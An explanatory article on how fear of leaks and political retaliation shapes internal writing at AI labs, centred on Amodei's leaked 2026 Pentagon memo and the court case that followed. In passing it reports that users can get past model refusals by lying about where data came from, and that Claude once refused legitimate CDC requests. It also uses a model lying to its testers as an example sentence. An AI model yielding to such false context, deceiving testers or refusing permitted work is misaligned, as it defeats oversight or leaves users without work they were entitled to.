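# Candid internal writing about safety at AI labs under the threat of leaks and political retaliation

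## What lab leaders write internally and who may come to read it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, rely on internal writing, as other large firms do. Their leaders write to staff and directors about dangerous behaviour in unreleased models, the governments that buy from and regulate their companies, and each other. Much of this writing is useful only if it is blunt. *Candid deliberation* is discussion in which people state their actual judgement, including doubts and criticism, before anyone decides.

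*Exposure* occurs when an internal text reaches readers its author did not intend, by any route. For an AI lab, those readers may include officials who can cancel its contracts or restrict its products. *Political retaliation* is the use of government power to punish a person or company for what it has said. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists a similar risk to its business, telling investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

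People who fear exposure may write less, and a company that writes less may understand its own dangers less well. But outsiders also learn much of what they know about these companies through exposure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relied on more than two dozen sources, who spoke to a reporter in November 2026 about the widening gap between AI's power and human control of it.

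### The texts

Company-wide posts have the most readers, reaching thousands of people within minutes at a large lab. Chief executives use them to explain a decision, answer a rumour or set the company's attitude towards a rival or a government. Strategy memos usually go to executives and team leads. Leaders use them to weigh options, such as whether to release a model or take a military contract, and include the guesses about other people's motives that look worst if published.

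Risk assessments are more technical. In them, a safety team records what a model did in tests, how much harm could follow, how sure the team is and which safeguards would make release acceptable. The team's confidence level is often the most valuable part. "The monitor would probably miss this half the time" helps a decision-maker far more than "monitoring has limitations". Board papers condense this material for directors, who do not work at the company day to day and rely on what management gives them. *Board oversight*, the directors' work of learning about a company's main risks and acting on them, depends largely on those papers.

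In chat, people write half-formed objections, jokes and quick answers that they wouldn't put in a memo. They write private notes only for themselves, to work out what they think, but a court can still order the notes to be handed over.

### Routes of exposure

A *leak* is an unauthorised disclosure of internal material, usually to a journalist. Any reader of the material can leak it, sometimes within minutes. Companies try to prevent leaks with access limits, contracts and the threat of dismissal, but none of these is reliable. In January 2025 Meta's chief information security officer, Guy Rosen, warned staff in a memo that leakers could lose their jobs. *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel* (Pringle, 2025) reports that someone promptly passed the memo to The Verge. Contracts may still deter people when they can't be enforced. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced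 From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that many of Google DeepMind's London staff signed a promise not to disparage the company as a condition of employment. One of them thought the clause served to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it.

*Discovery* is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged, which can include email, chat and diaries. The process is slow, and documents can surface years after someone wrote them, when the context has been lost. The company can contest the scope of a request or seek an order limiting who sees the material, and a judge settles these disputes. It can also claim *privilege*, a legal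 rule that keeps certain communications, such as those seeking a lawyer's advice, out of evidence. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant documents and cannot lawfully delete them.

Officials, the outside readers best placed to retaliate against a lab, can also demand documents without suing anyone. Congressional committees issue subpoenas, and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can issue their own compulsory demands. Deadlines often run to weeks, and negotiating scope can add months. A company may challenge a demand in court, but one that needs contracts or permissions from the same government has a reason to give way. Congressional committees also maintain that attorney-client privilege does not bind them, so a letter between a lab and its lawyer that an opponent in court could not obtain may still reach a hostile committee.

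*Whistleblowing* is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The employee chooses when to report and to whom, and legal protection depends on who receives the report and what it is about. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary US whistleblower laws cover people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that lab employees fear are not illegal. Company policies can cover more than the law does. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes a question about whether they cover credible safety concerns that involve no breach of a specific policy.

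A company often gets some warning before an employee goes to the press. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that sources usually raise the matter informally first, then try an official channel, and approach the press last. So a working official channel is a company's best defence against leaks. OpenAI (2026) has published a revised policy on raising concerns. Transformer had earlier criticised the company for running its channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint became a dispute.

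Under mandatory disclosure, lawmakers decide what a company must publish or report and when, but the company chooses the wording. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send state officials summaries of certain internal risk assessments, though they may redact some of what they publish. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its risks in a filing called a Form S-1. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft on 1 June 2026, and the public version followed on 26 October. Some of its contents apparently became public earlier, since *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) appeared in Deccan Chronicle on 3 October. A filing is written separately for outsiders, so the internal documents stay private, but the people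 who write them must still consider that a court may one day compare the two.

### How writers respond

A *chilling effect* occurs when people say or write less because they fear the consequences. Inside a company, fear of exposure can lead people to stay silent, soften their wording, write to fewer readers, talk instead of writing, or send everything through lawyers.

Meta has been unusually open about avoiding subjects because of leaks. 404 Media obtained audio of a January 2025 staff meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that everything he said leaked. The Washington Examiner's *Meta issues warning after Zuckerberg complains ‘everything’ he says gets leaked* reports that he called some subjects "value-destroying" for him to talk about and said he would leave them out. The human resources department said it would skip questions that "might be unproductive if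 they leak", according to Entrepreneur's *‘There Are Repercussions’*. 404 Media noted that Zuckerberg did not address Meta's $25 million settlement with Donald Trump. Leaks may explain that omission, but a chief executive has other reasons to avoid such a subject in front of staff, and leaks are a convenient excuse.

An author can soften the wording, changing "The model lied to its testers" to "we observed some inconsistent behaviour", or keep the blunt sentence and send it to twenty people instead of two thousand.

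*Displacement* occurs when people continue a discussion but move it from lasting writing to speech, disappearing messages or a smaller group. Sending a document to fewer readers is a mild form. Moving to speech goes further, because it leaves no record except people's memories.

Lab leaders can keep writing candidly but route it through lawyers to try to bring it under attorney-client privilege. This works less well than many office workers suppose. Copying a lawyer into an email does not make it privileged if its purpose was business rather than legal advice. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so an opponent in litigation can still ask whether a model failed a test.

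| Response | What colleagues lose | What later readers lose | What the board loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The judgement, and the chance to dispute it | Any sign that someone had the thought | The warning, with no visible gap to prompt a question |
| Softened wording | The degree of alarm and of confidence | What the author really believed at the time | A basis for ranking one risk above another |
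| Fewer readers | Objections from people outside the circle who know the detail | Little, if a copy survives | Little if directors are in the circle, a great deal if they are not |
| Speech or disappearing messages | Exact wording, and everything said in their absence | The record of who knew what, and when | A text against which to check management's account |
| Lawyers | Free circulation and plain technical language | Access, unless the company waives privilege | Some bluntness, though counsel can still brief directors fully |

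These responses protect against different threats. Sharing a document with fewer people makes a leak less likely but doesn't protect it from legal discovery, which can include even a private diary. Speaking instead of writing leaves no document to hand over, though witnesses can still testify about the conversation. Legal privilege may keep a memo out of court, but a colleague could still photograph it and leak it.

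### What exposure can improve

An author who expects strangers to read a memo has reason to check the figures, separate knowledge from guesswork and leave out insults, all of which helps colleagues too. The prospect of exposure also makes it risky to say one thing in private and another in public. A company can respond by hiding the private statement or correcting the public one.

Anthropic's S-1 shows some of this pressure, since companies that mislead investors in such a document face legal liability. The company told investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length is a poor measure of candour, though,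 because every added warning also helps to protect the company from lawsuits. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the document mentions existential risk only briefly, and judges that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The legal duty to disclose evidently led the company to mention the subject, but the company could still choose its tone.

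Exposure can also draw attention to a warning that managers have ignored. Managers have a stronger reason to deal with a concern if the employee who raised it might take it to a regulator or a newspaper. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, told Transformer that well-built internal channels catch risks early and keep small problems from growing.

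### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose each of *n* readers independently leaks a text with probability *q*. Each reader keeps it private with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Chance that any one reader leaks | 20 readers | 2,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.2% | about 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2% | about 86% |

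Even a very loyal staff is therefore a risky audience if it is large enough, and the risk grows with each post. If a chief executive sends ten posts to 2,000 people, each of whom leaks one text in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that at least one post leaks.

Treating readers as independent is a simplification, because they share an office, talk to each other and react to the same sentence, so an inflammatory memo raises everyone's *q* at once. If nine memos in ten are dull and never leak, while the tenth has a *q* of 1 in 1,000, the average *q* is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that a randomly chosen memo leaks from 2,000 readers falls from 18% to about 9%. For the inflammatory memo it is 86%. The memos that leak will tend to be the ones their writers least wanted outsiders to see, such as Anthropic's memo of February 2026 about the Pentagon and OpenAI. *q* also varies between groups of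 readers. A group of twenty is easier to investigate than a group of 2,000, which lowers *q*, unless the twenty are in the middle of a power struggle.

The expected cost is the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm, and the harm depends on who might retaliate. In an invented example, an embarrassing week in the press costs $1 million and the loss of government business costs $1 billion. With 2,000 readers and a 1 in 10,000 chance (*q*) that any one of them leaks, the expected cost is about $180,000 in the first case and $180 million in the second. Each of the first readers adds roughly *q* times the harm, which is $100 in the first case and $100,000 in the second. Few people's comments on a draft are worth $100,000 to the company, so an author who reasons this way will drop nearly everyone from the list, even though each of them would almost certainly keep the secret. A government that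 becomes more willing to punish can therefore shrink internal discussion even if staff are as loyal as before.

The formula counts only the company's loss from a leak and omits any benefit to the public, which may be considerable.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

A researcher with full access to a lab's archive would see only the texts that survived, and could not tell whether a warning was missing because nobody was worried or because nobody wrote the worry down. A mild sentence is also ambiguous, since it may reflect mild concern or a cautious author. Leaked documents are no better as a sample, because people leak what is striking. The cleanest method is to compare what the same people say before and after a change in who can read it, as economists have done with the Federal Reserve, but no lab has offered outsiders the chance to make that comparison.

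People who hold back from colleagues may also hold back from an interviewer. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, examined 44 sessions at a global consulting firm in which employees filled in a survey and then talked to an AI interviewer about the same themes. In 20 to 41% of sessions, depending on the cutoff for a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable score and later voiced a substantive concern. Even then, employees softened what they said and limited how far they went. The firm is not an AI lab, but the result is a reason not to take a reassuring staff survey at face value.

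There is little evidence from AI companies. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of the leading labs, and the top reasons concern careers, not leaks or governments. The survey suggests that silence is common, but it does not show how much of it comes from fear of leaks or political retaliation. Some of these workers might speak more freely if they had a safe way to reach outsiders.

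Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, covered a report commissioned by the US government that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. That finding doesn't show how much those workers withheld from colleagues. AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, that asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026, and no published study seems to have measured how much fear of exposure changes what people at these labs write.

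## Anthropic's leaked memo about the Pentagon and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, leads the company largely by telling its staff what he thinks. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he spent a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on the company's culture. He said that with 2,500 employees he could no longer follow every model and product, but he could still explain to everyone what the company was doing and why.

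Every two weeks, Dario Amodei speaks to the whole company for an hour. He talks through a three- or four-page document about Anthropic's models and products, the rest of the industry and world politics, then answers questions. Employees call these talks "Dario Vision Quests", a name he tried and failed to stop. Between talks, he writes in his own Slack channel, often about worries that staff have raised in internal surveys.

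Amodei told Patel that speaking to everyone directly achieves something that passing a message down six levels of managers does not. He also wanted a reputation for telling the company the truth and admitting problems. He said leaders often have to communicate defensively in public because so many people interpret things in bad faith, but he could be "entirely unfiltered" with colleagues he trusts. He added that Anthropic tries to hire people it can trust.

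A chief executive's frankness does not guarantee that employees will speak openly. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) likens Amodei's approach to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and notes critics' worry that such a culture can make employees more closed off. Some Anthropic staff evidently do challenge Amodei. A hostile opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) cites a Business Insider report that on the company's Slack "people just argue with Dario". The columnist meant this as a criticism, but a company that wants to hear about its mistakes could see it as a good sign.

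### The Gulf memo of July 2025

Staff had mostly justified Amodei's trust. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, wrote that Amodei's long posts "almost never leak" and could find only two that had: the memo about the Pentagon and a Slack message about raising money in the Middle East. Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, dates the Slack message to 20 July 2025.

WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes from it. Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would enrich "dictators". He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available there, and thought that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful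 AI arrives. But he wrote in the message that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He called this a real downside and said he wasn't thrilled about it.

The message was embarrassing but good internal writing. Amodei stated the benefit, the moral downside and his reason for accepting it, so an employee who disagreed knew exactly what to dispute. The leak also helped outsiders, who could compare his private reasoning with his public warnings about authoritarian governments.

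Two leaks are very few for such a large audience. Suppose, for illustration, that Amodei had sent 100 long posts to 2,000 people each. Two leaks would then mean that each reader had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking any given post. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because Heath could count only the posts that journalists published.

### Five days inside the company

The Pentagon had given Anthropic until Friday 27 February 2026 to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The company held out for two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That day President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a *supply chain risk designation* for the company, a US defence procurement measure that excludes suppliers seen as a possible route for sabotage. OpenAI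 announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Within a few hours Amodei had written a 1,600-word post about these events, and it went to more than 2,000 employees.

The post stayed inside the company into the following week. On Tuesday 3 March, Amodei told a Morgan Stanley conference that Anthropic and the Department of War had "much more in common than we have differences". The Information, a technology news site, published the memo on Wednesday 4 March, the day Anthropic received a letter confirming the designation. Amodei apologised on Thursday 5 March. By then, the memo had "put negotiations in jeopardy", according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump*. The court record offers more evidence on whether the memo also worsened the government's penalties.

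### What Amodei told his staff

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* describes the memo in detail. The memo's most technical passage concerns OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" and relied partly on a "safety layer" to prevent abuse. Amodei judged that in military use such measures were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

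He argued that a model can't enforce limits that depend on facts it has no access to, such as whether a human will review its output before anyone acts on it, whether the data it is analysing came from Americans or foreigners, and whether those people agreed to have it collected. Models can refuse requests, but not reliably, and a user can often get past a refusal just by lying about where the data came from.

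Amodei also wrote that Palantir, the data-analysis contractor through which Anthropic served US agencies, had proposed a classifier, a program that would supposedly detect and block certain uses. He thought Palantir had assumed that Anthropic's real problem was unhappy employees who needed placating. A person who knew OpenAI's plans said OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defence, so the anecdote is weak evidence about OpenAI's own safeguards.

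Amodei did not count the Pentagon's requirement for a human in the loop when weapons fire as a real constraint, because it was a Biden administration policy that Hegseth could change on his own. He also reported that late in the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". That phrase covered the use he feared most, and he found the request "very suspicious".

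Amodei wrote that the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic included its failure to donate to Trump or give him "dictator-style praise", and said that OpenAI's leaders had done both. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a Trump political fund. Amodei also listed Anthropic's support for AI regulation, its frankness about matters such as job losses, and its refusal to give up its two exceptions.

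Amodei was harshest about OpenAI. He accused Sam Altman, its chief executive, of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the administration could punish it more easily. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal 'Straight Up Lies'* quotes Amodei as writing that the companies differed in that OpenAI "cared about placating employees", while Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses". He thought the public had seen through Altman's account but worried that OpenAI's staff had not. He called them "sort of a gullible bunch" due to "selection effects", meaning the kind of person who joins OpenAI. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also called OpenAI's supporters "Twitter morons".

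### The apology

Amodei's public apology only partly retracted the memo. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised "for the tone of the post", said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and called it an "out-of-date assessment of the current situation". He said he had written it within hours of the three announcements, on a difficult day for the company, and denied that Anthropic had leaked it or told anyone else to.

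He did not retract any specific claim, including the 80% figure, the donations and the remark about dictators. He also repeated a mild criticism of OpenAI's deal, which he said OpenAI itself had later characterised as confusing. "Out of date" described some passages better than others. OpenAI had changed its contract since the Friday and Anthropic had been talking to the Pentagon again, but the facts about who had donated to whom could not have changed in six days.

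A Pentagon official could read the phrase "careful or considered" as a withdrawal of the whole memo, while an Anthropic engineer could read it as an admission that Amodei had written it in haste, though he still believed most of it. The ambiguity probably suited Amodei, who needed to calm the government without telling his staff that he had misled them.

The rest of the statement seems aimed mainly at customers and the military. Amodei assured customers that the designation was narrow, praised Anthropic's past work with the military and offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost during a transition. He did not apologise by name to Altman, OpenAI's employees or the president. The day before, Martin Peers of The Information had suggested that Amodei's best hope was a "full-throated apology", at least for the comment about dictator-style praise, but the statement didn't mention that comment.

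The apology also gave Anthropic's employees some reason to wonder whether Amodei will stand by his next post. In February he had said he wanted staff to know that he told them the truth, but in March he said publicly that a long post to them did not reflect his considered views. He could fairly reply that a first reaction can still be honest, and he had told Patel that leaders at AI companies face dozens of decisions in a day, with no time to weigh each one. But he could have said in the memo that it was a first reaction. That one sentence would have told employees how much weight to give the memo and made the later apology easier to believe.

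### Judgement or anger

Albergotti (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* that the memo served little purpose because everyone at the company already knew how Amodei felt from his public protest. Heath, too, was struck mainly by the contempt for Altman, but he also noticed "more granular detail" about why the talks had failed. They seem to be describing different parts of the memo. Staff knew Amodei was angry, but they were less likely to know about the late offer on bulk data or his argument that a model can't enforce a rule when it can't see the facts the rule depends on.

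Those passages were useful. An engineer at Anthropic could test the claim about safeguards, and might have replied that 20% was too low or that a better classifier would change the answer. The contract detail showed why a few words were worth fighting over. Amodei's concern also gained some support before the memo leaked, when OpenAI revised its deal to forbid deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that used commercially acquired personal data. Altman conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Lawyers and employees still doubted the new wording, because a ban on "deliberate" surveillance may permit incidental surveillance.

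The insults were much less useful. Nolan reports that the memo angered people who had broadly sided with Anthropic, partly because many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position on military use. Amodei was calling some of his allies gullible. If he hoped to win over OpenAI's staff, insulting them was a poor way to do it, and his own employees learned nothing about the contract from the insults.

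The passage on the administration's motives is the hardest to judge. Amodei was guessing, but he stated his guess with more confidence than his estimate about safety theatre. The government's motive still mattered to the company's strategy. A better-drafted compromise might have ended the dispute if the government really objected to two contract terms, but better drafting wouldn't have helped if it objected to political disloyalty, and the company should then have been preparing for court and for the loss of federal business. A leadership team needs to hear which of these its chief executive believes. It's less obvious that 2,000 people needed to, and he could have told them the dispute was partly political without using the word "dictator".

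Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon's terms, so Amodei used most of the memo to explain that decision and keep up morale, which is not candid deliberation in the strict sense. Staff could still influence what came next, such as whether to compromise or sue, but he devoted the end of the memo to public opinion and OpenAI's employees. The leak exposed some real analysis mixed with a good deal of anger. It is weaker evidence about what happens to safety discussions than a leaked risk assessment would be, because people can report that a model failed a test without insulting a competitor.

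### Should he have expected the leak?

Albergotti thought the memo "would no doubt leak", and the Washington Times columnist wrote that any rational chief executive could have predicted it. The column quotes an anonymous Anthropic shareholder, who told the New York Post that a normal chief executive would know he was "risking a lot by saying this all in writing".

This judgment is partly hindsight. By Heath's count, Amodei had years of experience suggesting that his staff did not leak his posts. But most of those posts were less contentious, and every journalist covering the dispute had a reason to ask for this one. He should have considered a leak much more likely than usual, even if he had no reason to think it was certain.

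The shareholder objected only to Amodei putting his opinion in writing. Amodei could have made the same remarks in his next fortnightly talk, which would have left no text to photograph, but someone could have recorded it, as happened to Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Splitting the memo would have been better. The whole company could have received the argument about safeguards and the contract, while only a few executives and the board discussed the president's motives. Most employees would have missed some of their chief executive's thinking, but far fewer people could have leaked the most damaging part.

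Gregory C. Allen, a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that it was up to government officials to tolerate the friction. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon and OpenAI deal* (2026), he warned that punishing Amodei for it would harm relations between the technology industry and the national security establishment.

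Allen and the critics can both be right. Amodei was careless, but a careless remark to colleagues is still a bad reason for a government to punish a company. The case for writing nothing down does get stronger, though, as officials become more willing to retaliate. If officials ignore rude memos, a chief executive can occasionally write one without much risk, and employees get the useful material it also contains.

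Officials can reasonably reply that a military buying AI has some interest in its supplier's attitudes, because these may influence how the product behaves. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence who had handled the negotiations, said on a podcast on 6 March that he did not trust Anthropic's model for weapons design. He blamed a "policy bias" that he said came from the company's culture, its people and the written principles on which it trains the model. He didn't base that remark on the memo, but a leaked memo is an obvious place to look for evidence of a company's culture. This argument supports buying from another company much more than it supports penalties that go beyond the purchase.

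### What changed afterwards

Amodei kept writing to his staff after the leak. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), citing a November 2026 Washington Post article, reports that he still leads the workforce through "essays, long memos posted in Slack and twice-monthly all-hands talks". These are the channels he described to Patel in February, and nothing in the description suggests that his audience has shrunk.

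Amodei may have kept writing long memos but dropped the kind of sentence that embarrassed him in March. Outsiders can't tell without seeing his later memos. One press account suggests he was still blunt with people close to the company. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, by Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, describes a 2026 meeting with investors and advisers at which a director proposed a charm offensive to improve the public's view of AI. Amodei rejected the idea, saying "That's what people have done in the past". The exchange reached the press even though the meeting must have been far smaller than his Slack audience.

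It is unclear whether Anthropic tightened its leak controls, for example by restricting Amodei's channel or tracking who opens his posts. Any such change would be hard to attribute to the memo, because two mistakes in March would each have given the company's security team reason to act. According to the Washington Times column, Anthropic accidentally released source code and left internal documents in a publicly accessible store.

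Reports of a change have been most misleading about hiring. In August, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that Amodei was concerned about people joining for the money rather than the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* traced the resulting uproar to that single line. The most extreme version was Landymore's *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (2026), which reports the same concern about money but no statement by Amodei like the one in its headline. Three weeks later, Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) again cited a source familiar with Amodei's views, possibly the same person.

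That second Axios report also describes an interview question that seems to have been in use well before the memo leaked. One applicant recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Two former employees said the question had not previously been part of the process, but posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, suggest that candidates were already getting it in 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says the company has held some form of culture interview since its founding.

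By December the concern about money was more than hearsay. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reports that Amodei wants new staff to focus on more than money, after the company's share offering created hundreds of millionaires. He had justified being unfiltered with staff by saying he trusted the people he hired, so if he trusts newer employees less, he has a reason to tell them less. This is an inference, since none of these reports links his doubts to leaks. Money might even make staff more discreet, because employees who still own shares have more to lose from a leak that hurts the company than those who have sold them.

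The share offering has probably given Amodei a stronger reason for restraint than the leak did. US securities law limits what a company may say to promote its shares before they go on sale. In 2011, before the discount company Groupon's share offering, a staff memo by its chief executive, Andrew Mason, leaked and drew regulators' attention because it defended the company's finances. Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to review what Amodei wrote to thousands of employees in 2026, at least when he touched on revenue, rivals or the government.

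Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s reputation* (2026) shows that the company now treats Amodei's reputation as a risk to investors. At the $965 billion valuation that Landymore cites, a leaked post that moved the share price by 1% would change the company's value by nearly $10 billion. Mowshowitz reads the filing as an attempt to claim a great mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". Amodei's memo, which called OpenAI's staff gullible, does not fit that image.

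Investors who dislike Amodei's style have limited power to change it. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. So if Amodei has become more guarded with his staff, he probably chose to be, on legal advice or because of what happened in March. The offering followed the leak so closely that even someone who could read all his posts would struggle to tell which of the two caused the change.

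## The US government's penalties against Anthropic and the court record

Amodei's memo leaked near the end of a contract dispute that had begun the previous autumn. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War did not seem worried by those terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

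### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exceptions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

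Amodei objected that a use of AI for surveillance can be lawful because nobody foresaw it. He told Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He objected to use in weapons because he thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. The department answered that the government, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations to carry out. In any case, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the exceptions and could not see how the military used Claude.

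Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The penalties

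On 27 February, President Trump banned Anthropic from federal systems, gave some agencies six months to phase out its technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth's announcement went beyond the designation by barring military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this restriction would have prevented a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the restriction.

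Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It was narrower than his post, excluding Anthropic only from supplying national security systems. He relied on two procurement laws that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin suspended the penalties on 26 March in a preliminary injunction, so its estimate remains a forecast by Anthropic, the plaintiff.

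### The government's case

Officials said they could no longer trust Anthropic. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, live-blogged a hearing on 30 July at which James Harlow argued the government's case for the Justice Department. Harlow said a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but nobody can do that with a frontier model. He said Anthropic could build its policy views into the next version without telling the Department of War, and that each update would be another opportunity to do so. He pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude had refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

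The government also wanted control of military operations, because commanders cannot plan around a supplier that might refuse a request. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits.

Michael's third complaint was about Anthropic's conduct during the negotiations. His four-page memo of 2 March was the only risk analysis behind the designation. In it, he wrote that the company had used the talks for "public relations" and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He added that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. Harlow said such a question could reflect a "corporate moral judgment" that might end up in a future model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the department on similar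 grounds. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The evidence against Anthropic was thin, though the general worry is reasonable. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers then emphasised the risk of a sabotaged update, but the department tests each new model and decides whether to install it. The disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the penalties, Amodei had told officials that he had no objection to the operation in question. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan,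 added that a real saboteur would have agreed to everything and kept quiet.

### The negotiation emails

The emails between Amodei and Michael became public on 30 June because the government filed them on the public court docket. Agencies must give a court the documents behind a challenged decision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, concluded from the emails that the dispute was more about who decides how the military uses AI than about access to Claude.

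The correspondence was courteous. On 15 January Amodei wrote that Anthropic made its proposals with "tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department's principle of all lawful uses, and both men complained about "noise" in the press. A later email, which Anthropic submitted separately, was more damaging to the government. In it, Michael told Amodei on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier Michael had called the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

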